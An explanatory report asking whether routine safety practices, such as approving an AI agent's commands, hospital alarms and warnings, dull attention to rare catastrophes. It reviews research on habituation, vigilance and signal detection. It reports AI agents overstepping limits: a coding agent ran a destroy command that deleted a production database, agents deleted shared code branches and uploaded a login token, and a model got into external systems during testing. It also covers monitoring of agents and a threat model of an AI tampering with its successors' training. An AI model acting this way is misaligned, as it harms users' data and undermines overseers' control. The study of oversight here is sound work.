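# Do frequent, easy safety practices dull attention to rare catastrophic risks?

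## What is a safety ritual, and how could it affect attention to catastrophe?

A safety ritual is an easy, recurring, scripted activity that people carry out in the name of safety. Pilots read checklists aloud before takeoff, factories hold fire drills, and software engineers click "approve" before an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) runs a command. The term applies whether or not the activity works. Many of these rituals exist partly because of a tail risk, a very unlikely outcome that would cause very great harm. People performing the ritual will almost never experience that outcome. It is an open question whether repeating the ritual without incident keeps them alert to the rare disaster or makes them less alert.

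An engineer might spend an afternoon working with a coding agent that needs approval to list a folder, run tests, or install a package. The engineer approves a hundred such requests and nothing bad happens. The next request is for a command that would delete a live database, and it looks much like the others on the screen.

Something close to this happened on February 26, 2026, to Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, though he had delegated even more than the engineer in the example. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how he was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" of what exists. The state file was still on his old computer, so the agent began creating a long list of things that should already have existed.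 Grigorev found this odd, stopped the agent and asked why. He then told it to delete the duplicates and copied the old state file across to help. Without his noticing, the agent loaded that file, which described the real course platform. It then wrote that Terraform's "destroy" command would be cleaner than deleting things one by one. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. The command deleted two and a half years of student work and the automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a surviving copy and restored it a day later. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but Grigorev put more of the blame on his own willingness to delegate destructive commands.

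### What AI organizations repeat

Approval prompts come most often, and the person using the agent answers them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says users face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. They approve 97% of the prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests with little scrutiny after many harmless ones. The harm at stake is usually local. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites an internal log in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. The prompts also guard against agents that have picked up hostile instructions from a web page or that pursue goals of their own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see the latter in practice.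 Since August 2026, the company has been shifting approval from people to software. On several paid plans, a classifier (a second model that sorts commands into safe and risky) now judges commands by default, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Reviewers of flagged transcripts see far less, because software screens every transcript first. OpenAI has a monitor that rates each session of its internal coding agents within 30 minutes of its end and alerts the company's safety oversight and security incident teams to possible trouble, AI News reported. In about five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. LLMBase put the number that called for human review at about 1,000, or six or seven a day for all the reviewers together. The catastrophe they are watching for is a model that works against its developer. Anthropic's *Responsible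 Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a bad case, in which an AI system with wide access inside an AI company tampers with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

Most of the remaining practices come from a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical framework sets capability thresholds, such as being able to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and commits the developer to test whether a model is near one. If it is, the developer must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, restrict what users can do with it, and halt deployment or development if those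 protections are not ready. Only nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. California law now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document explaining how its practices line up with that law and with the European Union's code of practice. But some commitments have loosened. Anthropic once promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has recommended its most ambitious standards to the whole industry without binding itself to them unilaterally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but the research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these are not hard commitments.

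Capability tests are the most routine part of a framework. The developer's evaluation teams, sometimes with outside testers, run them on new frontier models, typically during training and again before release. Some companies also test on a schedule. Microsoft checks its models at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver aims for every quarter. Most frameworks cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

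Safety reports record the results. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide what to do next. These reports cover the full range of catastrophes, up to what Anthropic calls existential threats. OpenAI writes safety reports for its launches. David Robinson led the work on 12 of these reports before he quit in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

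Much less is public about staff training and incident drills. Staff training is not among METR's nine common elements. Its most obvious use would be against the theft of model weights, since one deceived employee can let a thief in, but the frameworks' headline commitments give no schedule for it. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic pledged to run exercises for three emergencies, but didn't say how often: a pause in training, a security breach involving model weights, and a severe "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards). The July 2026 version doesn't include exercises among its eight governance measures, though this doesn't prove that the company stopped holding them.

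At least on paper, the practice that people repeat most guards mainly against small, local harm, and the one in which people would rehearse for a catastrophe has no fixed schedule.

### Two hypotheses

The hopeful hypothesis is that repetition builds vigilance. Someone who reads commands all day learns what a normal one looks like and notices an odd one sooner. Checking becomes a habit that people keep up even when they are tired. A team that checks together also keeps reminding itself that the danger is real, which matters when nobody on the team has ever seen a catastrophe.

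The rival hypothesis is that repeating safety rituals reduces attention to catastrophic risks, which could happen in three ways. One is habituation, in which people respond less to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence, so they look less carefully at the hundredth prompt than at the first. Another is false reassurance, in which people feel safer because they performed the ritual and take less care elsewhere. The third is crowding out, in which people spend their time and money on frequent small dangers and leave only what remains for the rare large one. This can happen even if everyone stays alert.

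| What to look at | If repetition builds vigilance | If repetition uses it up |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases caught, as harmless repetitions pile up | Steady or rising | Falling (habituation) |
| Dangerous cases caught after a break, or after the warning changes its look | About the same, or slightly worse from lack of practice | Better again (habituation) |
| How dangerous people think the work is, once the ritual is in place | As dangerous as before, or more so | Less dangerous, though nothing about the danger has changed (false reassurance) |
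| Time and money for rare, severe dangers | Growing along with the routine work | Shrinking as routine work grows (crowding out) |
| What happens when someone abolishes the ritual | People miss more | People miss no more than before, or fewer |

Approval rates alone are very weak evidence of whether reviewers are paying attention. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, and one who never reads them approves 100%. Anthropic's 97% approval rate is lower than both, presumably because people also refuse commands that are harmless but unhelpful. A better test is to plant a known dangerous case in the normal workflow and record whether the reviewer catches it.

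Catastrophes happen too rarely for researchers to learn much by counting them, so nearly all the evidence is about substitutes such as planted cases, alarms, near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and everyday injuries. Applying a result about any of these to catastrophes requires a further argument.

The two hypotheses can also both be true, but of different rituals. Habituation should be a much bigger problem for a person who clicks through a hundred prompts a day than for a reviewer who gets a few pre-sorted transcripts, at least if a fair share of those transcripts contain something concerning.

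### Noticing, judging and acting

"Attention" covers at least three things that can decline separately: noticing a signal, judging it dangerous, and acting on that judgment. Grigorev did all three once that evening, when he saw the long list of new resources, thought it made no sense, and stopped the agent. Later he failed to notice the agent unpacking the old state file. He did notice the destroy command, but misjudged it because the agent's stated reason sounded fine. He would probably have approved the command again if another prompt had appeared at that moment.

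Studies often don't separate failing to notice a danger from misjudging it or noticing it and going ahead anyway. When a reviewer approves a dangerous command planted as a test, we can't tell from the click alone whether they never read it, read it and thought it harmless, or felt uneasy but approved it because the work was late. These failures need different remedies. A more striking warning helps reviewers who aren't looking, but does little for those who read the command and thought it harmless.

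Grigorev could stop the agent himself, but in a company the steps fall to different people. According to METR's excerpts of OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, while the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The launch could therefore go ahead even if the testers were alert and right. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers have failed to learn from past technological disasters, argues that safety culture performs no safety action itself, and is valuable largely because it makes it legitimate for a junior operator to override a senior one and for people to refuse to proceed when they foresee a failure.

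eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August 2026, after an unreleased model got into external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. This is at least one case of a developer acting on a safety problem, which counts against the idea that these companies treat safety practices as a formality. But OpenAI acted only after an actual incident, and it is much harder to say whether a worrying result in a routine test report would have led to a pause.

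### Why safety culture is harder to build in AI

David Manheim, a researcher who works on AI risk and policy, argues in a 2023 preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, that most safety measures turn into box-ticking when the people carrying them out don't care about safety. He cites carmakers that cheated on emissions tests as an example. Audits and standards can help a great deal if people do care, so he thinks the culture has to come first, and he sees several reasons why AI companies will struggle to build one.

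The reason most relevant to rituals is weak feedback. People pay attention to a risk when they are constantly exposed to it or when failures hurt them personally, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future, or fall mainly on people other than those responsible. Unlike an airline pilot, who shares the passengers' fate, a researcher who misreads a test for biological-weapons capability will very likely never experience any consequence of it. Manheim adds that safety cultures elsewhere grew around routines such as checklists and exercises, which deal with present hazards. He argues that most AI risks are poorly suited to such routines, so AI companies need something else to reinforce the culture. His suggestions include audits, red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses), and systematic attempts to identify future risks.

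Manheim's other reasons are about the AI industry. Safety culture usually requires agreement on what the risks are, and the AI industry has no such agreement. The field took its habits from academia, where few researchers think about the dangers of their own work, and from start-ups, which like to move fast. Established cultures are hard to change. AI companies don't hire for safety-mindedness, and they don't put safety ahead of profit the way he says airlines, hospitals and nuclear operators do.

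Robinson came to a similar view from inside OpenAI. In his resignation essay, he blamed the culture and wrote that fixing problems as they turn up "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safety measures. This is one man's testimony, though few people can have had a closer view of how a safety report gets written during a launch. He complained that rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, which sounds more like crowding out than habituation.

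One part of Manheim's argument is out of date. In 2023, AI developers had few present hazards to build a routine around, but now they have many. Agents misbehave in small ways often enough to fill an incident log, and engineers who lose a branch of code or a database suffer the consequences the same day. Manheim thought this kind of direct, personal feedback was missing. But an engineer could become very good at preventing such losses without giving any more thought to an engineered pandemic or a model that deceives its developer.

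## Do people stop noticing warnings that are repeated?

Someone who moves into a house beside a railway line notices every train on the first night. A month later they barely notice the trains, which are as loud as before. This is called habituation. Researchers have found it in laboratory animals, plants and even cells outside the nervous system, so it doesn't require carelessness, and conscientious people should be prone to it too.

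### How habituation works

*Learning in Plants*, a paper on the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, lists several standard features of habituation. The response falls fastest at the start and then levels off, so the householder loses more attention between the first and second trains than between the nineteenth and twentieth. It falls faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent. It recovers after a break, so the householder hears the trains again after two weeks away, though the second round of habituation tends to be faster than the first. Habituation also spreads to similar stimuli, so if a new freight service sounds like the old trains, the householder may not notice it even at first. The response returns when the stimulus changes. The householder responds fully to a train that blows its horn, and for a while may respond fully to the ordinary trains too.

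One explanation is that the brain builds a model of a stimulus the first time it appears and automatically compares later stimuli with that model. If they match, the brain responds less and relies on the model instead. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to computer warnings. A user who glances at a familiar-looking box relies partly on memory of earlier boxes and may miss any text that differs.

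Habituation is easily confused with tiredness. Tired people respond less to everything, while habituated people still react normally to something new. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* uses reversibility to tell the two apart, but sleep also reverses tiredness, so for people the response to a new stimulus is a clearer test.

A reasoned decision to ignore an alarm is different from habituation. A nurse who knows that a restless child keeps dislodging a sensor may hear the alarm, judge it harmless, and stay with another patient. To an observer she looks the same as a habituated nurse, because both are slow to respond. A new alarm sound would catch the habituated nurse's attention, but it would give this one no reason to come. She would come sooner if fewer of the past alarms had been false. Responding less because of past false alarms is called the "cry wolf"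 effect.

### Fifteen people in a scanner and a fake app store

Vance, a researcher in information systems, and his colleagues at Brigham Young University have come closest to observing habituation to warnings as it happens. An earlier brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, reported a dramatic drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. The study covered a single session, so it did not show whether people recover from one day to the next.

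In the longer study, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days in a row while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest rotated through four versions, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. To check for tiredness, the researchers also added 20 new software pictures each day, since a tired participant would respond weakly to those as well as to the repeated warnings.

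Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. People's eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 places per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Overnight, participants regained about 0.37 of these fixations per warning, which the researchers estimated was roughly half of what they had lost over the day's four viewings. Within a session, people lost interest about a third more slowly in warnings whose appearance changed than in fixed ones, but changing the appearance did not improve overnight recovery.

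People don't ordinarily view 160 warning images in a quarter of an hour while lying in a scanner. And someone who looks less at a warning may still obey it, having recognized it at a glance. So Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps a day from it on their own phones for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time, or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started.

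The 102 students who stayed in the study saw fewer than five warnings a day. At the start, they refused 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in color, layout or animation refused 76%. Each additional unchanging warning cut the odds of a correct refusal by about 3%, an effect that compounded over some 70 warnings. After a day or more without warnings, the odds roughly doubled, though this estimate is imprecise. More than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission, so the decline can't be due to the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

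Habituation may not be the only reason the students ignored warnings. None of them suffered any harm from installing a dangerous app, so they may have sensibly concluded that nothing bad would happen. The researchers concede that this cry wolf effect is a rival explanation, but point out that the students with changing warnings suffered no harm either and did much better. The 21-point gap between the groups must therefore come from how the warnings looked. The group with changing warnings still lost 11 points, which may reflect leftover habituation, learning that the store was harmless, or impatience, because every refusal meant finding another app before the day's task was done. Students had become worse at refusing dangerous permissions even though, at the end, they still rated the four permissions as very worrying, 6 out of 7 on average.

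### Hospital alarms

Hospital monitors track heart rate, breathing and oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Most of these alarms need no action. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 40 sessions with 36 nurses at a children's hospital, using up to six cameras in patients' rooms. Physicians reviewed the footage to decide which alarms had led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. These made up 12.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward.

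The team then timed how long the nurse took to come or look in after potentially critical alarms that sounded with no clinician in the room. They sorted these alarms by how many needless alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Modeled response time, intensive care | Modeled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
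| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This looks like alarm fatigue, a slower or absent response to alarms after many that needed no action, but the raw times from the ward show a less simple pattern than the model does. After 80 or more needless alarms, the median response took 8.3 minutes, slightly less than after fewer than 30. The slowest responses, however, were much slower. A quarter of alarms went unanswered for more than 57 minutes after 80 or more needless alarms, compared with 18 minutes after fewer than 30. If the nurses' attention had dulled generally, they should have been somewhat slower every time. The pattern looks more like nurses answered many alarms promptly and dismissed others, though it rests on only 58 alarms. The sample was also too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how sick the children were.

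A larger study by the same group did not find the effect. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that Bonafide's team filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children and adjusted for many such factors. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 needed action. The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They took about half as long with patients who had already had an alarm that needed treatment, and nearly twice as long when family members were in the room, presumably because a parent would call for help. Bonafide and his colleagues concluded that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to signal a threat to life.

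This looks like fairly good judgment, but it doesn't rule out habituation, because a two-hour window is too short to show a loss of responsiveness that developed over years. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8. That difference could reflect slow habituation, but it could also reflect nurses learning which alarms they can leave.

Staff in Swedish emergency departments similarly responded differently to serious and minor alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals. The two larger departments had about 120 alarms an hour. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds, and slowed by one second for about every 128 additional alarms an hour. For low-severity alarms, they slowed by one second with fewer than five additional alarms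 an hour. Doubling the number of alarms in a busy department would therefore delay the response to a serious alarm by about one second and to a minor one by about 25. Staff were clearly still telling serious alarms from minor ones, although pressing a button to confirm an alarm doesn't show that they attended to the patient.

### Reminders that doctors have already declined

Doctors get written alerts too, including warnings from prescribing software about dangerous drug combinations and allergies, and reminders about vaccines or overdue tests when they open a patient's record. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared two explanations for why doctors dismiss so many of these alerts. One is overload, meaning that doctors get more alerts than they have time to sort into useful and useless. The other is desensitization,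 meaning that doctors respond less to the same alert over time. The study covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centers in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years.

The results favored the overload explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. The pattern was similar but weaker for drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had almost no room to fall.

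To test desensitization, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders month by month. Acceptance dropped after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. This result may not contradict the computer-warning experiments, because the clinicians already had dozens of other reminders in the same software. If habituation spreads to similar stimuli, they were already habituated to the new reminders before the count began. Monthly averages would also miss a drop that comes with the second exposure. Ancker and colleagues cite another team's study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

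When clinicians had dismissed a reminder once, they dismissed 88% of its later appearances for the same patient. This may not be due to inattention, because a doctor who had a good reason the first time, such as the patient refusing the vaccine, will usually still have it the next time. The researchers didn't check which dismissals were mistakes, so we can't tell from their data how much harm the repetition did.

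### What counts as alarm fatigue?

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "alarm fatigue". *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many defined the term loosely or not at all. It proposes a working definition that combines the cause (frequent or needless alarms), the feelings (overload and emotional strain) and the result (slower or weaker responses). Adopting that definition means assuming that needless alarms slow nurses down, which is what the two filmed studies disagree about.

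Measurement is just as loose. The most common tool is a questionnaire. Only six of the publications used direct measurements, such as response times or counts of false alarms, and only two were laboratory studies. Questionnaires record how people feel about alarms, which may differ from how they respond. A nurse can be exasperated by the noise and still run to every serious alarm, while someone who no longer notices alerts at all may feel fine. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff didn't rely on their system's alerts because they weren't effective, "so there's no fatigue involved there". It is therefore unsurprising that the findings Michels and colleagues reviewed conflict on whether experience protects nurses, whether night shifts are worse than day shifts, and whether workload matters.

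Interviews can distinguish responses to alarms that a single score combines. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, interviewed 27 intensive-care nurses in southwest China. One described a colleague who ignored a device alarming right in front of him "as if he neither saw nor heard anything". Others said they heard an alarm, decided it wasn't serious and carried on with what they were doing. A few had seen colleagues switch off a blood-pressure monitor so that it couldn't sound. New nurses sometimes failed to notice an alarm beside them and sometimes stopped everything else to respond to a trivial one, while experienced nurses could tell the device and the urgency from the tone and color. The interviews can't show how common any of these responses are.

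Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, cite 98 serious alarm-related events in American hospitals between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal. Those deaths may not all have involved a nurse who had stopped listening, since alarms also fail because a battery dies, a lead comes loose, or nobody is at the monitoring station.

### Tornado warnings

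Tornado warnings are much closer to the case of a rare catastrophe than hospital alarms, which come by the hundred. A household may go months or years between tornado warnings, and a tornado can kill. Roughly three in four American warnings have been false alarms, so if false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, the effect should show up in how people respond to tornado warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, note that intuition and theory both predict such an effect, but that researchers had found little evidence of it. They compared tornado casualties since 1986 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. Such evidence about actual deaths is rare in this field. But places with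 many false alarms may differ from others in ways that also affect casualties, and a regression can adjust only for differences the researchers have data on. Casualty figures also don't show whether the victims had heard the warning and ignored it.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, studied residents of the southeastern United States directly and found the opposite. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a resident's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether the resident took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions of the local false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely are more likely both to remember false alarms and to act on warnings.

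If people don't know how often their local warnings are wrong, a reasoned loss of trust probably doesn't explain the extra casualties. Habituation doesn't require that knowledge, but it should depend on the number of warnings, and Lim and colleagues found that the number didn't matter. However, what people tell a researcher about sheltering may differ from what they do when a warning comes at night. The dispute remains open, but the safest reading is that false alarms about a rare, frightening danger discourage people from heeding warnings much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, though they may still lead to some deaths.

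### Frequency, sameness or lack of consequence?

Of these three features, sameness is the best-supported reason people stop noticing warnings. The app-store experiment varied only the look of the warnings, which accounted for two-thirds of the decline. No study of nurses or doctors isolates a cause as clearly.

Frequency also matters, though it probably just speeds up the loss of attention. Vance and colleagues describe an online experiment in which people who saw a message more often were only a third as likely to notice at once when its content changed. In a randomized trial cited by Ancker and colleagues, each additional public health message per week cut health workers' odds of remembering what a message had said by 41%. But high frequency isn't necessary, since the students' response to warnings declined even with fewer than five a day. More frequent warnings mean more repetitions each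 week and less time to recover between them.

Evidence from cutting the number of alerts is weaker than it looks. After one hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists dismissed 86% of the remaining alerts, down from 93% before the change. The rate would have fallen even if the pharmacists paid no more attention, because the deleted alerts were ones they nearly always dismissed.

Lack of consequence is the hardest factor to isolate. People tend to respond to a signal about as often as responding proves useful, and nurses responded faster to patients whose earlier alarms had turned out to matter. But those patients were probably also sicker, which could explain the faster response. None of the warning experiments varied whether ignoring a warning harmed the participant, so it is unknown how much of the loss a real consequence would prevent. Consequences probably affect whether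 people decide to respond to a warning more than whether they notice it.

Approval prompts for AI agents have all three features, and the hospital findings suggest that sameness is the most dangerous of them. Nurses who had heard thousands of needless alarms still reached a child with a lethal heart rhythm in about a minute, presumably because they could tell that alarm from the rest. On the ward that Bonafide's team filmed first, most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone. The message gave the room number and the word "monitor", whether the child's heart was failing or a sensor had slipped.

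## Why do people miss rare dangers they are looking for?

The hospital nurses had monitors that alerted them when to look. Someone who reads an AI agent's commands has to spot the dangerous one unaided, much as airport screeners and radiologists do. These people know what they are looking for and want to find it, yet they miss a lot, and a larger share when the danger is rare. Some of these misses come from inattention, but others happen even when people are concentrating.

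### Two hours in front of a clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why airborne radar operators in the British Air Force were missing German submarines. In place of the radar screen, he used a pointer that moved in a circle, one step a second. About once every 100 to 150 steps, the pointer skipped a step, and the person watching had to report it.

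In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes two-hour sessions in which people watched a clock hand for occasional skips. They missed many more skips after the first half hour and did not improve for the rest of the session. This decline in detecting infrequent signals over time is called the vigilance decrement. People who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely.

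Mackworth also tried two ways of keeping people alert. Some participants waited for telephone instructions while they watched. The only call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Others had a second display on which an aircraft entered a "danger zone" after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference to their detection.

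It isn't clear whether the telephone call worked because of its message or because it interrupted the watch. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute its effect to the interruption and note that urging people to be especially attentive did not help.

### Overload or boredom?

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that people miss rare signals because watching for them is demanding. In their view, a watcher has to make one decision after another without pause, which drains a limited capacity for processing information. This differs from the more obvious explanation, that the task is so undemanding that people's arousal falls and they stop noticing things. The paper reviewed studies of how demanding people find such tasks, what happens in the brain, and how people feel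 during a watch. People reported less engagement and more distress, and the changes were larger when the task was harder. Helton and Russell (2015) add that the theory concerns specific mental resources and doesn't assume that people run out of willpower in general.

The rival view is that the task gives the mind too little to do, so attention goes elsewhere. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) describe this as the brain's supervisory system withdrawing from work that doesn't need it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) support a version of this view in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

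The two theories imply different remedies. If watching drains a resource, people need a lighter load, with shorter shifts, regular breaks and fewer items an hour, and extra tasks would add to the strain. If attention drifts because the work is dull, people need more engaging work, such as more variety, feedback on their performance or a second task, and lightening their load could make their attention worse.

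Mackworth's half-hour break can't distinguish boredom from overload, because it gave people both a rest and a change. Short interruptions are better evidence. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Half a minute seems too short to replenish much, and Mackworth's telephone call gave people no rest, so both results favor boredom as the explanation. But waiting for that call made people worse at watching the clock overall, as a second task should if they were already overloaded. Also, if boredom were the only cause, a busier task should always help, yet in a meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, a faster stream of items made the decline much steeper in some kinds of task and slightly gentler in others.

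Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation is enough, and that several causes often operate at once. They report an older suggestion that rapid tasks wear out the processing of one kind of signal, while slow tasks lower alertness in general. If so, an engineer who gets a new approval prompt every few seconds mainly needs rest, while one who watches a dashboard where almost nothing happens mainly needs something to do.

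### Fewer targets, more misses

People can also miss rare targets when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search displays for a target and varied how often it appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is called the prevalence effect, and it also occurs in radiologists and airport security officers. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists later studies that found the same effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms and driving hazards.

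People seem to miss rare kinds of targets even when they often find other kinds. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches by players of a luggage-screening game. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the rate was 92%. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see, but Mitroff thinks players gave rare items less priority. The result counts against the hypothesis that practice with common dangers keeps people ready for the rarest ones, because these players found illegal items all the time.

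When targets become rare, people seem to give up on each search sooner and to demand more evidence before they call something a target. They may also get so used to pressing "no" that they press it before they have finished looking. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) say in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that such slips have not held up as a general explanation, though they may well matter to someone clicking "approve" for the hundredth time.

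*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. The true figure may be lower, because the smaller studies tended to find larger effects. Rarity did not measurably change how well people could tell targets from everything else.

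### How a careful reviewer can miss nine dangers in ten

Signal detection theory separates these two things. Suppose a reviewer gives every command a suspicion score. Dangerous commands score higher on average, but scores vary, so the scores of harmless and dangerous commands form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d′. The reviewer flags every command that scores above a *threshold*, so a reviewer with a high threshold rarely flags anything. The threshold is written c and measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

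The best threshold depends on p, the share of commands that are dangerous, and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Flagging a command is worthwhile if a dangerous command is at least b times as likely as a harmless one to get that score, where

b = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

With bell curves, a dangerous command is e^(d′x) times as likely as a harmless one to get a score of x. Setting this equal to b gives the best threshold:

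c = ln(b) / d′.

The reviewer then misses a share Φ(c − d′/2) of the dangers and flags a share Φ(−c − d′/2) of the harmless commands, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a sensitivity of 2, this gives:

| Share of commands that are dangerous | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Dangers missed | Harmless commands flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
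| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 1,000 | −1.16 | 1.6% | 56% |

The second row describes a reviewer who reads every command carefully and tries to make as few mistakes as possible. Out of 10,000 commands, 100 are dangerous. The reviewer lets 90 of those through and flags about 5 harmless ones, which makes about 95 mistakes. Someone who approved everything without reading it would make 100, only about five more. With the threshold at zero, the same careful reviewer would miss only 16 dangerous commands but would flag nearly 1,600 harmless ones.

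But this reviewer treats both mistakes as equally bad. If a miss is instead 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold drops. The reviewer then catches nearly all the dangers but also flags more than half of the harmless commands, and only about one flag in 58 is genuine. On the hospital ward that Bonafide's team filmed first, about one alarm in 100 needed action, and whoever handled the reviewer's flags would soon be in much the same position as the nurses there.

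Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the reviewer needs better sensitivity, perhaps from a clearer display of what each command will do. If sensitivity rose from 2 to 4 and a miss were still considered 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer would miss 0.5% of the dangers and flag 8% of the harmless commands.

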